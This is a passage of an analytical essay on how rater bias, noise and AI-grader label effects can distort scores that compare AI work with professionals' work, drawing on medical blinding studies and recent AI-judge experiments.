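| Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025 | Prompted models, then fine-tuned ChatGPT, against trained writers | No labels | About 26%, then 58%, no ties | Fine-tuning changed both quality and recognisability |

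## How far could rater bias move a capability score?

Medical researchers have come close to running such a study many times. In some clinical trials, two people judge the same patients, but only one knows which treatment each patient received. A consistent gap between their verdicts probably comes from that knowledge.

### The same patients, judged twice

These results are usually stated in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3.

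Suppose a blinded assessor finds unhealed wounds in 40 of 100 treated patients and 50 of 100 untreated ones. The odds of an unhealed wound are 40/60 with treatment and 50/50 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 0.667. An unblinded assessor agrees about the untreated patients but finds only 32 unhealed wounds among the treated ones, for an odds ratio of 0.471. Dividing 0.471 by 0.667 gives 0.71, the ratio of odds ratios. A value below 1 means the treatment looks better to the assessor who knows which patients received it.

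*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials of this kind with 4,391 patients. Most outcomes called for judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. The average ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). Later searches, up to 2024, brought the total to 66 trials with 9,451 patients. The average ratio was 0.71 (interval 0.55 to 0.92) in the 43 trials with enough data for the main calculation.

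A few misjudgements can produce a bias of this size. In the wound example, the assessors differ on 8 of 200 patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated that changing the verdict on about 3% of patients would have removed the bias in a typical trial. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, so there can be a substantial bias even when assessors agree on most patients. The neurologists who saw a benefit only when they knew the treatment are a well-known case, but Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn that it may be atypical. The effect appeared at some time points but not others, and reclassifying 2 of the 140 patients would have removed the bias.

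When outcomes were scored on a scale, unblinded assessors also exaggerated treatment effects, by 0.23 standard deviations on average, according to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 review.

The ratios varied widely around the average, from 0.02 to 14.4 across the 21 trials, and the bias can also change direction. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) describes four trials of an eye infection that compared a new oral form of a drug with the established intravenous form. The unblinded assessors favoured the established treatment, although the confidence interval just included no bias. Perhaps they doubted that the oral form could work as well. A rater who doubts that a machine can write a lease memo could be biased against the machine's work in much the same way.

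Industry-funded trials in the larger collection had a ratio of 0.57, as one would expect if a stake in the result makes the bias worse. But these trials also differed in other ways, and the interval (0.37 to 0.88) easily includes the overall average.

### Why did a larger study find nothing?

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, analysed 1,153 trials for the MetaBLIND project. For outcomes that called for judgement, they compared trials with and without blinded assessors and found a ratio of 1.01, or no average effect. Hróbjartsson also worked on this study, so the conflicting findings don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

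Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patients, while MetaBLIND compared trials that had blinded assessors with other trials of similar treatments that did not. The MetaBLIND comparison is more like comparing a blinded study of one AI model with an unblinded study of another. Trials without blinded assessors may also have had sicker patients, looser procedures or weaker versions of the treatment. If these differences made the treatments less effective, they could hide the assessors' exaggeration.

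This explanation is plausible but not proven. Moustgaard and colleagues point out that other flaws in unblinded trials should usually make blinding look more important than it is. When they adjusted for several of these flaws one at a time, the result hardly changed. On the other hand, trials that have the same outcome judged twice are rare, and researchers may choose this design where they already suspect bias.

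The estimates of 0.71 and 1.01 are also closer than they look. MetaBLIND's interval runs from 0.86 to 1.18 and overlaps with the other estimate's interval between 0.86 and 0.92. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three earlier reviews of trials with both kinds of assessor and got 0.86. Cancer trials give mixed results. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* cites one analysis in which doctors at the trial sites overestimated how often tumours responded, and several others that found no clear difference between site doctors and central reviewers.

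Two verdicts on the same patients are better evidence about raters, because only that design holds the work constant. A real average bias somewhat smaller than 0.71 would fit most of the data.

### From odds to win rates

Suppose fair raters would prefer the AI's lease memo in 50% of comparisons, with no ties. Its odds of winning are 1. If bias against AI multiplies those odds by 0.71, they fall to 0.71, and the win rate becomes 0.71 / 1.71, or 41.5%. A model that deserves 75% has odds of 3, which fall to 2.13, so its score would be about 68%. In general, if p is the fair win rate and r is the ratio,

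biased win rate = r × p / (1 − p + r × p)

This calculation is only an illustration. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average to correct even a medical trial, and applying it to AI requires further assumptions. The calculation assumes that every rater knows which memo is the AI's, and that the bias multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the quality of the work. It uses the size of the medical bias but not its direction. Assessors in medicine usually favoured the new treatment, and raters who hope AI will succeed could raise its score instead, from 50% to 58.5%.

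The result also depends on what the 0.71 multiplies. A trial's odds ratio compares the odds in two groups of patients, but a win rate has only one set of odds. If 0.71 applied to the kind of odds ratio that Chakrabarty and colleagues report for paired choices, a fair 50% would fall only to 45.7%.

The bias on rating scales offers a rough check. Suppose scores for the human and AI memos follow bell curves with the same spread, and raters take 0.23 standard deviations off the AI's scores. If the memos are equally good on average and the scores in each pair are independent, the AI would win about 43.5% of comparisons.

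The table applies several ratios to the same two fair win rates. The first row comes from the swapped-label experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which true labels cut the AI's win rate for rephrased texts from 51.2% to 35.2%.

| Source of the ratio | Ratio | A fair 50% becomes | A fair 75% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online raters who saw both labels | 0.52 | 34% | 61% |
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 21 trials | 0.64 | 39% | 66% |
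| Same outcome judged twice, 43 trials | 0.71 | 41.5% | 68% |
| Pitre and colleagues, same outcome judged twice | 0.86 | 46% | 72% |
| Moustgaard and colleagues, different trials | 1.01 | 50% | 75% |

Results from professionals vary widely. Among the Czech lawyers and students who scored one document higher for correctness, 35 favored the one labeled as human work and 7 favored the other. That bias is far stronger than any in the table, while Microsoft's engineers showed almost none.

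Most published comparisons carry no labels, so the bias can act only where raters recognise the AI's work. If they do so in 35% of comparisons and judge the rest fairly, a fair 50% becomes

0.35 × 41.5% + 0.65 × 50% = 47%

and a fair 75% becomes about 72.6%. The figure of 35% comes from the invented example of a blinding index of 0.35.

Real recognition rates vary widely. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. If the lecturers guessed at random when they didn't know, they truly recognised about 21% of the texts, and a fair 50% would become about 48%. The three German doctors identified ChatGPT almost every time, so the full 8.5-point loss could apply in their case.

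The 47% figure also depends on raters recognising good and bad AI work equally often. If the recognisable memos are mostly weak, many would have lost anyway. Suppose that, without bias, the AI would win only 25% of the 35 recognised pairs but 50% of all pairs. Bias then lowers its score by about two points instead of three.

### Adding random error

Random error needs its own correction, because it pulls a win rate towards 50%. If raters pick the wrong memo one time in five, independently of each other, two of them will agree 68% of the time. That is close to the 71% agreement in GDPval, so an error rate of this size is plausible. The table shows the effect of these errors, of a bias of 0.71 in every comparison, and of both together.

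| Fair win rate | Random errors only | Bias only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 19% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 41.5% | 45% |
| 75% | 65% | 68% | 61% |
| 90% | 74% | 86% | 72% |

Noise and prejudice both lower a strong model's score. A model that deserves 90% scores only 72%, and most of that loss comes from noise. When the model is weak, noise raises its score while prejudice lowers it. A model that deserves 25% scores 31%, even though every rater is prejudiced against it.

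We therefore can't attribute a low score to hostile raters without some idea of how noisy their judgments are. Having several raters judge each pair reduces the noise but not the bias they share, so the score moves towards the "bias only" column. That column is closer to the truth in the first and last two rows, and further from it when the works are evenly matched.

### Errors in the AI's favour

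Raters' preference for polished and longer work can inflate an AI's win rate even in a perfectly blinded study. The padded peer reviews, for example, got higher ratings because they were longer.

Raters do look beyond appearance. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the experts' reasons for rejecting AI work in GDPval. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Attention to format becomes a bias when a rater lets a memo's layout make up for a fault that would have cost the client money.

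Mistakes that raters miss are the more serious problem for a capability score. Suppose the AI's memo wins 55 of 100 comparisons, but 10 of its winning memos and 4 of the lawyer's give the wrong notice deadline, and nobody checks. If all 14 verdicts should have gone the other way, the AI deserved 49 wins. Whether missed errors help the AI in practice depends on whether AI or humans make more of them, and the studies of peer reviews disagree about that.

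Adding raters may not correct one rater's errors. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had 15 experts predict the results of website experiments, in which companies show visitors different versions of a page to see which works better. The experts agreed well (average kappa 0.53), but only 48.5% of their predictions were right, and a majority vote got 24 of 50 right. Their errors overlapped so much that the 15 experts were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

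Predicting how strangers will respond to a web page is probably harder than finding a wrong date in a memo. But some faults in a memo become apparent only later, such as when a landlord challenges the tenant's right to leave. A panel of lawyers could agree on which memo is better for reasons largely unrelated to which one would withstand that challenge.

Blinding can make a score less accurate if it removes a bias against the AI but leaves one in its favour. Suppose the AI's correct score is 50%, its polish multiplies its odds by 1.3, and dislike of AI multiplies them by 0.71. A fully blinded study would report 56.5%, and one with labels would report 48%. The labelled study is closer to the truth because the two biases nearly cancel. Researchers can't count on this, since they don't know the size of either bias in advance. They still need to control length and check facts.

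### Scores near a threshold

A bias of a few points matters most when a decision depends on whether the score is above or below a threshold. With a ratio of 0.71 and raters who always recognise the AI, any model whose unbiased score is between 50% and 58.5% would appear worse than the professionals. If raters recognise the AI in 35% of comparisons, that range shrinks to 50% to 53%.

Whether a score that is too high or one that is too low does more harm depends on the decision. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once its model matches experts at some hazardous task. Raters who mark down AI work would delay the safeguards, so the developer should worry most about a score that is too low. A law firm deciding whether to send out the model's memos without review should worry about raters who are swayed by polish or miss errors, because they make the score too high. In both cases, it would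 be sensible to set the threshold with some margin against the more harmful error, or to take the cautious option when the score is within several points of the threshold.

The same error affects economic estimates based on these verdicts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) credits an AI system with a task's full dollar value if an AI grader judges that its work wins or ties against an expert's, and with nothing if it loses. If a bias cut the rate of wins and ties from 50% to 41.5%, and affected low-value and high-value tasks equally, the estimated value would fall by 17%. One close verdict on a high-value task could add or remove that task's full value.

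### Rankings of models

Models with different styles can suffer different amounts of bias. Say unbiased raters would prefer one model to lawyers in 52% of comparisons and another in 50%. Actual raters recognise the first model in 60% of comparisons, perhaps because its answers sometimes include its name, as Grok's did, and the second in only 10%. If recognition multiplies a model's odds of winning by 0.71, the better model scores 46.9% and the worse one 49.2%. The ranking reverses even though the raters have nothing against either model in particular.

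Comparing AI models directly with each other avoids bias from a general dislike of AI, but not from a preference for a familiar product. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts preferred OpenEvidence's answers for accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, 40.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38.1% with Claude Opus 4.8. OpenEvidence still came out ahead of all three, so ties must not be counted as wins in these percentages. Each percentage has a margin of error of about ±6 points, and a modest preference for one system's style could produce differences of a similar size.

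The researchers also recalculated the results counting only strong preferences as wins. This check is useful because a mild bias should mostly change close verdicts. If a ranking changes when those verdicts are excluded, it is too fragile to rely on heavily.

### Trends over time

Scores can rise from one model to the next because raters recognise the models' work less often. Suppose every model would win 50% of comparisons if raters never recognised its work, and that recognition multiplies its odds of winning by 0.71. If the share of comparisons in which raters recognise the work falls from 90% to 20%, the score rises from 42% to 48%, even though the work is no better.

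A similar effect may have contributed to a gain in GDPval. The instructions that raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points got rid of the black squares in its PDFs and told it to avoid unusual characters and excess words. These changes make the work better for a client, but they also remove clues to its source. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't test how often experts recognised the model before and after, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from better work and how much from fewer clues.

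The experiment on literary passages allows a better guess. General readers, who hadn't marked down passages that looked like AI work, also chose the AI's writing more often after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that its win rate for writing quality among these readers rose from about 57% to 70%. Removing a penalty for recognisable AI prose can't easily explain this gain, so the fine-tuned text was probably more appealing in its own right. The much larger gain among trained writers, from about 26% to 58%, may come partly from removing such a penalty.

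Recognition can't explain the whole rise in GDPval's best score from 47.6% to roughly 74%, counting ties. Suppose experts recognised every piece of work by the earlier model and none by the later one, and that their bias had a ratio of 0.71. Removing that bias would raise 47.6% only to about 56%, or to about 64% with the online raters' ratio of 0.52. The rest of the rise most likely comes from better work, though more polish or a change in the raters' tastes could also play a part.

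Raters' attitudes can change as well. If other professions become as relaxed about AI as Microsoft's engineers, scores will rise even for models that stay the same. Researchers could measure this by including some of an old model's work in each new round of comparisons. If the old work scores higher than before against the same human baseline, the raters have changed.

### When the bias is too small to matter

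To create the AI's lead from an even contest, a bias would have to multiply the AI's odds of winning by the ratio of its wins to its losses. A win rate of 60% would require a factor of 1.5, and the law professors' 75% would require a factor of 3 if there were no ties. A bias as strong as the medical average would multiply or divide the odds by 1.4, so by itself it could reverse only results between 41.5% and 58.5%.

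Some studies report much larger leads. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), raters scored an AI's and a human's consultation for the same simulated patient without knowing which was which. The AI scored higher in 107 of 115 pairs of scores (93%), the human scored higher in 5, and 3 were ties. If their work were equally good, a bias would have to multiply the AI's odds of scoring higher by about 21 to produce that result. In the German study of drug information, ChatGPT 3.5 lost 207 of 210 comparisons, and a bias would have to divide its odds of winning by 69 to produce that from equal work.

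A modest bias about the source can't explain a wide margin, but other problems might. All 115 pairs of scores came from four raters, who used a 21-item scoring guide. If that guide resembled the one used to develop the AI, the AI had in effect been prepared for the test. A strong liking for lists could likewise explain why the Japanese doctors preferred GPT-4 in more than 80% of comparisons.

A 3-point bias from partly recognised work also matters little in a small study, such as one with 100 comparisons, because the sampling error is much larger.

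## Does replacing human raters with AI graders remove the bias?

Using an AI grader instead of lawyers may remove the raters' personal stakes from a comparison, because the grader has no job to protect and no colleagues to offend. However, the company that trained it may have a stake in the result, and the grader can still respond to source labels or favour a particular kind of prose.

### The same labels shown to people and to models

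Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, gave people and AI models the same test. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same 30 styles. Between April and June 2025, 556 people and 13 AI models compared the two versions and had to choose the one that matched the style better. In a second study, 14 models judged their own and one another's passages. The table shows how often raters chose the AI's text.

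| Raters | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The last column overstates how much the AI would lose in an ordinary labelled comparison, because it adds the harm from a true AI label to the benefit of a false human one. With true labels alone, the AI lost 7.5 points among people and 19.6 among models. The corresponding odds ratios are 0.74 for people, close to the 0.71 from medical trials, and 0.43 for models. At a ratio of 0.43, an AI that deserves to win 50% of comparisons would win only about 30%.

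All 13 models showed a larger label effect than the people did. The effect on models was about as large when the original labels, which named Queneau or called the text "AI-generated", were replaced with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". It was about as large even when the AI label described an award-winning AI. These follow-ups tested only models, so Queneau's name may still explain part of the effect on people.

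One of the styles bans the letter "e", a rule that a simple program could check. The human version obeys it, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. The label still swayed the models, which chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time under its true label and 64% of the time under the human label. People chose it less often under the human label (18%) than under its true label (39%), though only about 30 people judged it in each condition.

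The models also gave a short reason for each choice. In the second study, swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of 5,846 cases, and the reasons usually changed to match the new choice. For example, models praised the phonetic spelling in the human version of a Cockney passage, but called it caricatured when that version was labeled as AI. A grader's plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the label didn't affect its verdict.

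### Newer models and disclosed AI use

More recent models show smaller and less consistent label effects. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four human-written documents from 0 to 10, changing only the file name. Compared with a neutral or human name, an AI's name lowered the average score by 0.09 points for GPT and 0.20 for Gemini, but raised it by 0.12 for Claude. Some individual documents showed larger effects. Claude scored one document 0.56 points lower when the file name credited Claude rather than a rival model, and another 0.75 points higher.

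These results don't show that newer models are less biased. A file name on a single document is a weaker cue than two contrasting labels side by side, and when there is no second text to compare, a small change in score can't change which one the grader prefers.

The machine learning conference ICLR requires every 2027 submission to state how its authors used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested whether this statement affects AI reviews. They took 150 submissions, replaced only the statement, and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers. Five were Claude and Gemini models, and the sixth was Jev, a system that returns probabilities instead of text.

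Stating that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings of any of the six reviewers, much as with Microsoft's engineers. Stating that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments significantly lowered three reviewers' ratings, by up to 0.48 points on a ten-point scale. All six gave lower ratings, by 0.22 to 4.12 points, when told that AI had done everything. The size of that penalty depended heavily on the procedure. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the largest penalty, took off only 0.51 points if it wrote a review before giving its rating.

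Small penalties can still change decisions. In a simulated conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, a second review alone would have led to the rejection of some accepted papers. Among reviewers that showed a significant penalty, adding the statement about an AI agent raised the share rejected by 8 to 18 percentage points.

The statement declaring an AI author was the only one describing AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the work, and the penalty may partly be a response to that omission. It's also reasonable to be more suspicious of experiments that no person has checked. But the reviewers checked neither code nor data, and the rest of the paper was identical, so in a comparison of human and AI work, lowering a score because of that suspicion is a label effect.

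### How can a label affect a model?

A language model receives the source label and the work as one piece of text, so the label can affect its verdict. Its training data probably contains many complaints about AI writing, so the words "AI-generated" may make a critical verdict more likely. Developers also train models on human preferences, which could teach them to favour human authorship as people do. Haverals and Martin suggested both explanations but did not test them.

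In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then scored sets on a seven-point scale. They wrote no stories, so they had no prose style to recognize. A set scored about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it the grader's own selection than when it was attributed to another language model, whether or not the label was true. This resembles an ownership effect, and a preference for human work can't explain it because both labels credited an AI.

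### Unlabelled work and a taste for AI prose

When the source is hidden, AI graders can instead favor AI work. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had five models from 2023 and 2024 choose between a human-written and an AI-written description of the same product, academic paper or film. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, while people who didn't know the source chose them 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for paper abstracts (78% against 61%) and film summaries (70% against 58%).

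Only 13 research assistants supplied the human verdicts, with six for each type of text. They could also state no preference, whereas the models had to choose. These weaknesses could explain much of the gap for films but probably not the 53-point gap for products. Calling the whole gap bias assumes that the research assistants' taste was the right standard.

Models don't favour AI text in every setting. In the first study by Haverals and Martin, unlabelled GPT-4 passages did slightly worse with models than with people. A preference found with sales copy may not hold for legal memos.

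The models also don't seem to favour their own text over other models' text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices from the experiment by Laurito and colleagues. After adjusting for how attractive all five models found each model's text, and for how much each model favoured AI text in general, it found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but the data are public and others can repeat the calculation.

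### Do models overrate their own work?

Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) found in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* that a model's preference for its own work can change with the scoring method. Four models wrote treatment recommendations for 16 invented diabetes patients, then scored their own and each other's work out of 100. They scored everything twice, once from their own medical knowledge and once with a rubric listing the points that each patient's recommendation should cover. The table shows how much higher each model scored its own work than the others'.

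| Model | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | +3.62 | +6.40 |
| Nemotron | +1.77 | +0.54 (not significant) |
| Qwen-3.5 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Gemma-4 | +0.89 | −4.38 |

Some of these gaps may reflect real differences in quality. With the rubric, the graders as a group also scored Gemma-4's recommendations below Qwen-3.5's, so Gemma-4's low marks for its own work needn't reflect a bias against itself. Chae and colleagues adjusted for quality and for each grader's severity. After they also excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same few scores, no self-preference remained in the unlabelled condition.

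The rubric had a larger effect on scores than self-preference did. Average scores for the seven clinical questions ranged from 74 to 78 without the rubric and from 27 to 66 with it. The rubric also made the gap between recommendations written with and without reference documents 1.8 to 5.1 times as large. Graders without a rubric apparently gave decent marks to almost anything that read well. But Baek and colleagues haven't yet compared the rubric scores with clinicians' judgements.

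### A generous examiner

A legal exam shows how far an AI grader's marks can differ from experts' marks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the 2025 qualifying exam for the Polish body that rules on public procurement disputes. The official examining committee and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, each marked the models' written rulings out of 100, with a pass mark of 50.

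| Author of the ruling | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three rulings, while GPT-4o's marks would have passed them. They disagreed most over the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave each ruling 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each one 28. GPT-4o had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, so missing information doesn't explain its higher marks.

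The committee probably knew that it was marking AI work, which may have made it stricter. But prejudice can't explain citations of articles that don't exist. GPT-4o also barely distinguished the worst ruling from the best, as its marks spanned only 5 points while the committee's spanned 29. It didn't mark any human candidates, so we can't tell from the exam whether it was generous only to AI work or to everyone. Generosity to everyone would make an unqualified model look qualified, but it wouldn't necessarily change which of two memos wins a comparison.

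In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), AI-written reviews were also slightly more generous than human ones. Among 18,000 reviews from ICLR 2026, the AI-written ones gave an average score of 4.43 and the human ones 4.13, although the two groups may have reviewed different papers. But some AI graders are harsh. Leysen and colleagues had AI models rate the same 150 papers, each with a statement that its authors had used no AI. The ratings averaged 8.08 from Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.95 from Claude Haiku 5.5.

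### What is an AI grader validated against?

Developers usually validate an AI grader by measuring how often it agrees with human raters, as OpenAI did for GDPval. Suppose an AI model deserves to win 50 of 100 comparisons of lease memos, but biased lawyers reverse ten of those wins and give it only 40. A grader that copies the lawyers perfectly will also give the model 40 wins and will agree with them 100% of the time, while a grader that gets every comparison right will agree with them only 90% of the time, so a developer who chooses the grader with the higher agreement will choose the biased one.

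An agreement rate also doesn't show which way the disagreements go. If a grader and an expert disagree on 34 of 100 comparisons, roughly the rate in GDPval, they will still give the AI the same win rate when the grader favours the AI in half of the disagreements and the human in the other half. If the grader favours the AI in all 34, the AI's win rate will be 34 points higher with the grader than with the expert. Developers should therefore report both win rates as well as the agreement rate.

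Agreement among AI graders is no better a standard, because they may share a taste, as the five models did for GPT-4's product descriptions. Verdicts from blinded raters with no stake in the result are a better standard, but those raters may still reward length or miss errors. Researchers can test a grader without relying on anyone's taste by planting errors. For example, they can put a wrong notice deadline in a copy of a sound memo and count how often the grader prefers the original. They should do this with both human and AI memos, since a grader might overlook more errors in one kind of prose than in the other.

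### Which remedies work?

Using a grader from another developer protects against a model favouring its own family. Żatuchin cites two 2026 studies in which this preference ranged from 3.4 to 11.5 points. But such a grader doesn't protect against preferences that models from different developers share. This limit applies to King and Worthington, who used GPT-5.5 to judge Claude's reviews.

Researchers need to show AI graders each pair in both orders because some models strongly favour one position. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B chose the first product 73% of the time. Averaging the two orders stops this bias from helping either side, but it pulls the result towards 50%. In the median set of choices for which Żatuchin had position data, order alone decided 40% of the items. Those items split evenly when averaged, so if the AI wins 80% of the rest, its overall average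 is only 68%. Researchers should therefore also report how often the verdict changed with the order.

Hiding labels removes the label effect if researchers also check file names and statements about AI use for clues to the source. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could collect these statements without showing them to an AI reviewer. Hiding the source is easier with an AI grader than with a colleague who has heard from coworkers where the work came from, but it does not remove any preference the grader has for AI prose.

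Fact checks can correct part of that preference. A program can look up whether a cited article exists, and a lawyer can check a deadline against the lease. As the Polish exam shows, someone also has to confirm that a grader given the right answer actually used it. Fact checks can't settle whether an argument is persuasive, so blinded human raters still need to judge that.

Researchers can also measure a grader's label effect by having it judge the same work under different labels. Unlike a human rater, a model can start each judgement with no memory of the previous one. Popov collected 10,944 scores for about $36. But the result may hold only for the exact set-up tested. When Popov gave Claude one of the documents as an uploaded file instead of as text in the prompt, a label that had raised the score by about 0.7 points lowered it by about 0.3. Researchers would need to repeat the test whenever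 they change the model or the way it receives the work.
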